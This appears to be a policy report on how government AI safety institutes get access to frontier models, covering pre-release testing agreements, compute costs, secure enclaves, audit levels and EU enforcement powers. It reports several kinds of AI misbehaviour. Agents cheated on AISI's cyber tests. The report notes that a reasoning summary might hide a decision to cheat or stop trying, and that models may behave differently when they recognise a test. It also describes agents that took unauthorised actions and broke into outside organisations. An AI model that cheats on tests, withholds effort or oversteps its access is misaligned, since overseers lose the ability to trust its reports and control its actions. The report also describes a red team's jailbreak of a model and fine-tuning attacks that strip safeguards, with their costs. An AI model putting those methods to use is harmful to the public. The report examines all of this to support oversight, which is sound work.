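CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios reported in May 2026 that the two deals were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding, which usually state intentions but aren't binding.

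On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering pre-deployment evaluations and other research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI can also keep testing the models after release (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group that works on AI and national security.

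The agreements also allow for tests in classified environments, which CAISI needs for questions that contain weapons secrets. It could not send such questions to a developer's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on isolated machines that the government has approved. It is not public who owns the chips in those machines.

AISI advertises pre-deployment access to leading models, along with "privileged access to their development approaches", and has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind (AI Security Institute). The detailed terms of its testing are mostly unpublished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant outside testers access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees.

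By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. AISI had tested over 30 models in the two years to December 2025, including some open-source ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The counts are not comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations. They also don't measure how thorough the work was, since a two-day search for weak safeguards and a hacking test of 780 attempts could each count as one evaluation.

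### Models with and without safeguards

Testers often need both the version of a model that the public will use, to measure how well its safeguards work, and a version that won't refuse, to measure what the model can do. They need the second version because a refusal to write an attack gets the same score as an inability to write one. Edwards reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason.

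In June 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Within a few hours of getting access, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, and a colleague found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that got the model to give harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes also got the model to use tools to carry out several steps of an attack, according to The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*.

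On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, only for approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group that uses Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before the launch, although it gave comparable American organisations access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI could still have used Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable models would have made it hard to measure hacking ability that way.

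### How much testing fits before a release

A test on a developer's servers has to fit into the time before release and stay within the rate limit, a cap on how many tokens a customer may send and receive per minute. Davies described the Fable 5 work on the day the model came out, so AISI must have had access at least two days earlier. Such details rarely become public, and AISI's and CAISI's rate limits are not public.

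The hacking evaluation costed in earlier sections gives an idea of what they would need. It consists of 780 attempts of 100 million tokens each, or 78 billion tokens in total. At an assumed ten hours per attempt:

agents running at once = 780 attempts × 10 hours ÷ hours available

tokens per minute = 78 billion ÷ minutes available

| Time before release | Agents running at once | Tokens per minute | Tokens per minute, excluding cached text |
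|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 130 | 21.7 million | 1.1 million |
| 10 days | 33 | 5.4 million | 270,000 |
| 30 days | 11 | 1.8 million | 90,000 |

The last column assumes, as before, that 95% of the tokens are cached. A tester with two and a half days needs twelve times the rate limit of a tester with 30 days. If the developer won't raise the limit, the tester has to make fewer attempts or cut the token budget, which can make a model look weaker than it is.

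These tests need little hardware. If the closed model were the size of the trillion-parameter model in the previous section, six four-chip nodes like those in Isambard-AI would have room for all 130 agents. Running those 24 chips for 60 hours would use 1,440 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4,300 at $3 each. The same evaluation costs about $71,000 at Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2, even with caching. The best closed models may be much larger than a trillion parameters, and the list price also has to cover research and profit. Still, AISI could probably find enough chips on Isambard-AI for tests like this if it had the weights.

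A government can't be sure of getting chips from a developer when demand is high, even if it needs only a few dozen and the developer has hundreds of thousands. In spring 2026, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to 70 organisations beyond the 50 that already had it. One of its concerns was whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

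As with AISI, it is unclear who pays for CAISI's tokens. Free tokens would matter more to CAISI because its budget is much smaller.

### What the interface leaves out

A tester who uses a developer's interface sends text and gets text back. That is enough to score a model on a hacking test, but a researcher with the model's weights could study much more.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers can train simple detectors on them, for instance to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Activations exist only on the machine that runs the model, so a remote tester sees them only if the developer records and shares them. The tester also can't fine-tune the model unless the developer offers this as a service.

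The reasoning that testers see may also be incomplete. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. A summary might omit the moment when an agent decided to cheat or stop trying. The full text would help AISI catch cheating, which it has repeatedly found in its cyber tests.

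Testing a model on its developer's servers can expose secret test questions, even when the developer is friendly. CAISI keeps its private benchmarks off Chinese developers' servers, but to test a closed American model it has to send the questions to machines that an American company controls, which carries similar risks. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions, and the company has a relationship with the government to protect, but CAISI can't easily check whether it complies.

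A remote tester also can't be sure that the model it tested is the one the developer releases. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and a later checkpoint can score much higher, as Mythos Preview's did. A dishonest developer could also swap models. Beers and Toner (2025) write in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that technical checks could one day rule this out.

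The tester also may not be free to publish what it finds. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on non-public information.

### When access stops

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

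British firms that had started building products on Fable 5 lost it overnight. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, reports that the models also disappeared from the large cloud services, including Amazon's, so buying access through another company did not protect them. Hazell works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI and uses the episode to argue for more British computing power. More chips alone would not have been enough, because the firms would also have needed Fable 5's weights or a good enough model of their own.

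AISI almost certainly lost access as well. The ban covered people defending computer systems in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Stack that AISI could not help Anthropic fix the models' weaknesses while the ban lasted. Such a weakness had worried the American officials, who acted on a jailbreak found by Amazon rather than on AISI's work, according to The Wall Street Journal.

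The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with checks on users' nationality, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, according to SC Magazine UK. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access to end the controls.

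In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before launch, the first time a developer had done this with a major model, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, which suggested that there was no general boycott. But later that month the White House asked both companies to hold back new models from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

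Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied Washington for it, as Stan reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

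Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on developers volunteering for tests "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

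A British law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain would strengthen AISI's position with reluctant developers, but it could not make an American company break an American export order. A developer might also delay its British launch. The EU AI Office already has a legal right to demand access. Yet ENISA, the EU's separate cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it did not have Mythos 5.1.

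### The White House's voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June also called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Developers can give national security agencies early access for a 30-day review, but the government gets no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review would be longer than the few days AISI spent on its Fable 5 jailbreak.

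The White House announced on 3 August that its AI model evaluation framework was complete, but it would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only companies that take part will receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

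Some features of the White House's AI framework have become public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) describes classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds. The framework covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The government can download an open-weight model only after its developer has published it. Nobody can recall the model by then, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

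The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many tokens the government's testers get, whose chips they use or what happens if a company runs out of time. There may be good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the rate limits or the cost of testing.

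The American government now has to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which cites CNBC. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. In June the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. AISI may therefore need the consent of both the developer and the American government before it can test a new model.

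### What the institutes and developers get from it

Despite its limits, developer-provided access is the only way these institutes have been able to test the best closed models before release. Developers pay to keep a new model running, which requires chips and engineers who know why it crashes. For an open-weight model, CAISI has to do that work itself or pay a hosting company.

Pre-deployment tests also help developers, who can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Anthropic's decision to tighten the safeguards later in June suggests that jailbreak reports can lead to changes, although it is unclear how much AISI's report contributed.

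AISI has some bargaining power because a developer that shuts it out can't get all of the same help from CAISI, the American centre. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

An institute that depends on goodwill may hesitate to criticise the companies that supply it, though AISI's conduct doesn't suggest timidity. It announced its progress against Fable 5's safeguards on the day of the launch, and in August it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory. About three weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Nothing public connects the two events, but an institute in AISI's position has to consider that publishing bad news could lead a company to withhold a model. Taylor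 (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

### The secure-enclave trial

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with AISI and Anthropic on a way to test a model without either side revealing its secrets. It used a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the trial, which went as follows:

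1. Anthropic supplied a model, and AISI supplied a set of biology questions with answers and the code to run the test.
2. Anthropic read the code but not the questions. Both sides then approved the code.
3. The model and the questions went into the enclave. AISI could not see the model's weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions.
4. The enclave ran the test and produced certificates proving that it had run only the approved code.

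Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours.

The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and questions from a public collection, so neither the model nor the questions were actually secret. This was a sensible way to rehearse, since a mistake would have done no harm. It also meant that Anthropic did not have to trust the enclave with a valuable model. The trial showed that a company and a government could agree on a test and enforce the terms with software, but it did not test whether the enclave would withstand a determined thief.

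Beers and Toner write that the basic research problems are solved but that the largest models will need significant engineering work. Part of the reason is that these models don't fit on one chip. One chip can easily hold the biggest version of GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and takes up 3 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. The trillion-parameter model in the previous section needs at least twelve chips. The enclave would have to cover all of them and protect the data passing between them, without slowing the model too much.

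Agents would be harder to test this way. In a question-and-answer test, all the questions can be loaded into the enclave at the start. An agent also needs a simulated network to attack, so the engineers would have to put that network inside the enclave too, or protect a connection to it that carries hundreds of exchanges per attempt. Anthropic would also have far more code to check before approving the test. OpenMined is working on ways to keep a tester's code private, which would help with secret tests but would require more trust from the developer.

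Besides hiding questions, an enclave that worked at full scale could in principle let approved code read a model's activations, or fine-tune a temporary copy, and report only the results. A company might accept an enclave on a public supercomputer instead of its own chips if it were satisfied that nobody there could copy the weights. AISI could then use its reserved share of AIRR to test closed models as well as open ones.

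OpenMined's approach would not give AISI the right to test models. In its trials so far, the model's owner could refuse any request, so Beers and Toner want laws to require cooperation with important research. Edwards reports that CAISI, the American centre, began working with OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential, so it evidently sees some promise in the approach.

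### What the frontier auditing paper recommends

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims, much as accountants check company finances. They propose "deep, secure access" to model internals, training processes, records of how a company uses its computing power, internal safety decisions and staff. How much an auditor sees would depend on the scope of the audit and how certain its conclusions need to be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this:

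| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper checks that take less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks strong enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

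On this scale, most testing that AISI and CAISI do through a developer's interface would reach AAL-1 at best. Moving up a level would depend mainly on what a company discloses. An auditor can read a safety team's records or interview its staff without much compute, and either could reveal a danger that no test would find.

Companies will worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit what information leaves the company. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. If information is too sensitive to share at all, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary. This would protect the company's secrets, but the auditors would be relying on another AI system that someone would also have to check.

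Under another proposal, audit findings would expire when the facts behind them change. A new checkpoint or a change in safeguards could trigger another review, with automated monitoring between reviews. This would suit models that change as fast as Mythos Preview did. However, testing would need inference continuously instead of only in the period before each release, and the developer or the auditor would have to pay for it.

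The proposal is mainly for private auditors, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments' expertise and capacity. Several contributors work for organisations that already test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in a larger market for audits. But some of their conditions would be hard for a government institute to meet. One is that auditors should be free from political influence, and CAISI stopped publishing its reviews in June because the administration told it to.

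Financial ties to developers also threaten an institute's independence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties, and want new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Free inference is a financial tie, so an institute that accepts it could at least publish how many tokens each developer supplied. This would reveal nothing about its test questions.

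## Fine-tuning attacks and independent research

In a fine-tuning attack, the tester retrains a copy of a model before testing it, to estimate what a malicious actor with the weights and some chips could turn the model into. AISI's own research sometimes also involves training new models from scratch.

### What an attack measures

Further training can remove a model's safeguards and make it better at a dangerous subject than it was on release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did both to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company was preparing to publish. They criticise developers for reporting only how often the released version of an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, because a determined attacker will alter the model first. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same limitation because it used the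 published version.

Because retraining changes the weights, the tester needs either a copy of them or access to the developer's fine-tuning service. If an attack through the service fails, the result is hard to interpret. The model may be resistant to the training, or the developer may have filtered the harmful examples out of the tester's data, which it could not do to someone who had stolen the weights.

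In the evaluations described earlier, AISI and CAISI tested closed models without changing them, and there is no public sign that a developer has given either institute the weights of a closed frontier model to retrain. An institute could more easily have used one of the fine-tuning services that some developers sell to ordinary customers. Developers do give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, but testing those doesn't show how much better a model would become at hacking, for example, after months of training on it.

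### Forty-two nodes or six

Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on. Suppose one layer of a model contains a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 × 16 and one of 16 × 4,096, and adds their product to the original grid. Together the thin grids have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original.

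For a trillion-parameter model with an add-on 1% of its size, the memory compares as follows:

| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | Small add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, at 2 bytes each | 2,000 GB | 2,020 GB |
| Gradients, at 2 bytes | 2,000 GB | 20 GB |
| High-precision copy, at 4 bytes | 4,000 GB | 40 GB |
| The optimiser's two averages, at 8 bytes | 8,000 GB | 80 GB |
| Total | 16,000 GB | 2,160 GB |
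| Isambard-AI nodes needed | 42 | 6 |

Full fine-tuning would take at least 42 of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes, or about 3% of the machine. This is a minimum because 42 nodes would leave very little memory for the intermediate results of each training step.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. Every token still has to pass through the whole model, and the software still has to trace errors back through it. The software skips only the corrections to the frozen weights, which reduces the work from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4.

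Training a small add-on to a model may be enough to restore an ability that safety training has suppressed, because the knowledge is still in the model's weights. The add-on has less room to store new knowledge than the full model, so an institute with only enough compute for this method may underestimate what an attacker with more chips could achieve.

### The Deep Ignorance study

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that was never trained on text about a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one that has learned about it and been trained not to help. AISI, where seven of the ten authors worked, collaborated on the paper with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

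To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model was trained on text from which nothing had been removed. The strongly filtered model's training data excluded every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training. The weakly filtered model had the same main stage, but in a shorter final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and let about half of them back in. Even the most thorough filtering the researchers tried took less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

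They measured biological knowledge with questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Random guessing would score about 25% on these questions:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, choosing between four listed answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, scoring each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

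The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the target subject and about the same on everything else. The second biology test is probably the better measure, because a model given all four answers can sometimes pick the right one from the wording. On the original version of the multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood far more. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not weaken them either. It did quickly undo circuit breaking, one of the best existing safeguards, which disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text.

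The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore be able to look up the information missing from its training, if that information is online.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what is possible. They fine-tuned each model four times, twice in full and twice with LoRA, and plotted the average. An attacker would use whichever run worked best, so the average may make the models look safer than they are.

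### What the study cost

The formula from the first section gives the compute for one training run:

6 × (6.86 × 10^9 parameters) × (5.5 × 10^11 tokens) = 2.3 × 10^22 operations

At 40% utilisation, that takes about 15,700 GPU-hours. The run actually took 15,632, or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate was this close partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. The chips reached 56% of their advertised speed rather than 40%, but the run needed about 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because the software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory.

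At $3 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $47,000. All the training was done under a $476,000 compute contract, enough for about ten full runs at that price. The attacks were far cheaper. They took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 to rent, though that may be the time for a single attack.

The data for the attacks cost much more than the compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of papers and test questions that had cost its creators more than $200,000, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. They suggest that good data, rather than chips, may be what limits attackers. Data may also limit an institute that wants to imitate an attacker.

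CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the chips used to develop the filters, and Isambard-AI provided the computing for the attacks. The new models were trained on the cluster of H100s, a chip Isambard-AI doesn't have. The full Isambard-AI had opened only that summer, too late for most of this work. Today one percent of the machine would cover about 30 such training runs a year.

### How far away a frontier run is

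Developers rarely publish the size of a training run, but their hardware gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Suppose OpenAI used a tenth of that for one 90-day run:

170,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 367 million GPU-hours

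At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The whole of Isambard-AI would need almost eight years to perform as many.

The table also shows the cost of repeating the Deep Ignorance experiment with larger models. A model with ten times the parameters would need ten times the text to keep the same ratio of text to parameters, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the cost by 100.

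| Training run | Parameters | GPU-hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Deep Ignorance model | 6.9 billion | 15,632 | 3 hours |
| Ten times larger | 69 billion | 1.6 million | 12 days |
| A hundred times larger | 690 billion | 156 million | 3.3 years |
| Assumed OpenAI run | not public | 367 million | 7.7 years |

A developer also pays for experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI cites a report by The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. At $3 per GPU-hour, this would buy 1.4 billion GPU-hours, as many as Isambard-AI provides in 29 years. Large developers probably pay less per hour, so their money buys more.

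The gap has since grown. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled within a year, reaching $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's securities filing, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

### What small models can show

A small model is good enough for many questions about how training affects a model. Researchers can train it several times and change one thing each time, which no institute could afford to do with a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues also published their models, so others can examine their internals to see how a model that never learned something differs from one that learned it and was then trained not to reveal it.

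Some results hold across a range of model sizes. An earlier study that O'Brien and colleagues cite used models of up to 500 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of theirs, and reached a similar conclusion about filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues don't assume the result will hold for much larger models, and they call for bigger experiments to find out.

OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss-120b, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction. This suggests that a developer has to filter thoroughly, and that a larger model may learn a subject from fairly little text. It doesn't contradict Deep Ignorance, because halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from.

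Other questions can't be answered with a small model because it can't do the task. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on five simulated networks, before and after training it to hack. Without hints, it scored zero both times, so the test could not show whether the training had made a difference. Similarly, a researcher who had repeated AISI's budget experiments with only the older models would have concluded that extra tokens hardly mattered.

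The most worrying behaviour may also need a capable agent. A model that can't work through a long series of steps would not have got as far as the agents in AISI's July incident, whatever its tendencies.

Large open-weight models fill part of the gap, since an institute can study and retrain them without paying for the original training. They are also improving quickly. About a year after gpt-oss-120b failed on OpenAI's networks, Kimi K3 completed an attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. An institute could now measure whether fine-tuning raises that success rate. Institutes still depend on developers to answer questions about the newest closed models, including how well their safeguards would survive retraining.

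### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had good engineers, good training software and at least $1 million for GPU time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

After the attack, the retrained model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Further training on biology, with access to a web browser, raised its scores on many biology tests, but it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" risk.

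Training on 264 hacking challenges raised the model's scores on professional-level challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

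OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. They describe the risk as of August 2025, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then.

A developer has advantages in this work. OpenAI could attack the model before publishing it, when a bad result could still have stopped the release. AISI has to wait for publication unless the developer shares the weights early. OpenAI also had its own training software and private biology datasets.

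OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because a weak attack would have made the release look safer. It chose the tests, ran the attack and decided when the attack was strong enough. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with the company on more tests, and the retrained model did about as well as o3 on them. This was a useful check on the scores, but it didn't test whether someone else could have trained the model to be more dangerous.

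Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models they used for comparison, saying they lacked the capacity to retrain them all. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. CAISI, with about $15 million a year, could not retrain every important model either.

An institute could repeat the work on gpt-oss-120b now that the weights are public. Full fine-tuning of its roughly 120 billion parameters, at 16 bytes each, needs 1,920 GB of memory. Five Isambard-AI nodes have exactly that much, so in practice it would take six or more. An attack on the scale that Wallace and colleagues imagined would cost much more than the $100 attack in Deep Ignorance, partly because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts to learn from. A budget of $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours at $3 each. One percent of Isambard-AI could supply that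 many hours once a year, while CAISI would need the whole compute budget implied for it by the Institute for Progress's formula.

### Compute for outside researchers

AISI also helps other researchers get compute. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI reliable and under human control. The project offered £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and grants of up to £1 million each, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Anthropic and UKRI are among the other partners. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that also takes part, put the fund at over £15 million and the AWS credits at "up to" £5 million.

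By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than $36.3 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to GovConExec (2026). The organisers expected to open a second round that summer.

At the exchange rate and rental price used earlier, £5 million in credits would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or 4.5% of what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. Split equally among 60 projects, that is 36,000 GPU-hours each, enough to train two models like those in Deep Ignorance. The split is unlikely to be equal, since some alignment research is mathematics and needs little compute, while one large training project could use a big share of the credits.

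A company contributes the credits, so they don't reduce AISI's own share of AIRR. Researchers spend them on Amazon's machines, so they also don't show how much compute AISI has. AISI says the project can also provide API credits, which pay for using models through a developer's interface. Researchers can use these to test closed models, but can retrain the models only if the credits cover a fine-tuning service. By contrast, when AISI gave Geodesic Research time on Isambard-AI, it was sharing public compute that it could have used itself.

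### How much developers spend on safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes new public measures of AI progress.

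Even 6% is a lot of compute by the standards of a public institute. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. Gan infers from the company's accounts that serving paying customers made up no more than 38% of its compute spending. If research used 60% of a million chips and safety work got 6% of that, safety work would have had 36,000 chips, more than six times the number in Isambard-AI.

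The percentage is uncertain. Gan points out that it rests on best-effort labels for one week's work, and that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool instead of planning it by type of work. The start or end of a large training run could change the share from one week to the next. The estimate also covers only research compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's chips would be lower.

Deciding what counts as safety research is even harder. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. A company that wanted to report a higher figure could relabel some of this work as safety research without running any new experiments.

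Other published figures use different baselines. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. That would be a far smaller share of its compute now, because the company has added so many chips since. Bengio and other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets, both money and compute, to go to safety and ethical use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring their models but sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan notes.

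Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are supposed to monitor measures like this one, and could check which jobs the company had labelled as safety work.

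## The EU AI Office and smaller institutes

AISI and CAISI can test closed models only because developers agree. The EU AI Office can order a developer to provide access, and the order can specify how fast the developer's servers must respond. But the Office has few testers, and the €9.08 million it set aside in 2025 for outside help with evaluations would not buy much compute.

### The legal powers and when they began

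Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office monitor whether developers comply with the Act, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model. It can do so only if the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. A request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

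An investigation therefore usually starts with documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of the system, because the Office can't judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how it was trained. The Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

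Obligations for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, left Article 92 unchanged, and the enforcement powers took effect on schedule. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

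Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned two incidents that summer in which the companies' agents broke into outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s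 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Insufficient information is one of the two grounds for an evaluation, so these cases could lead to the Office's first. There is no public sign yet that the Office has ordered access to a model. Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. It applies to models that developers put on the EU market, so the Office has less authority over a model that a company is still testing or has released only in America.

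### What the Commission can demand

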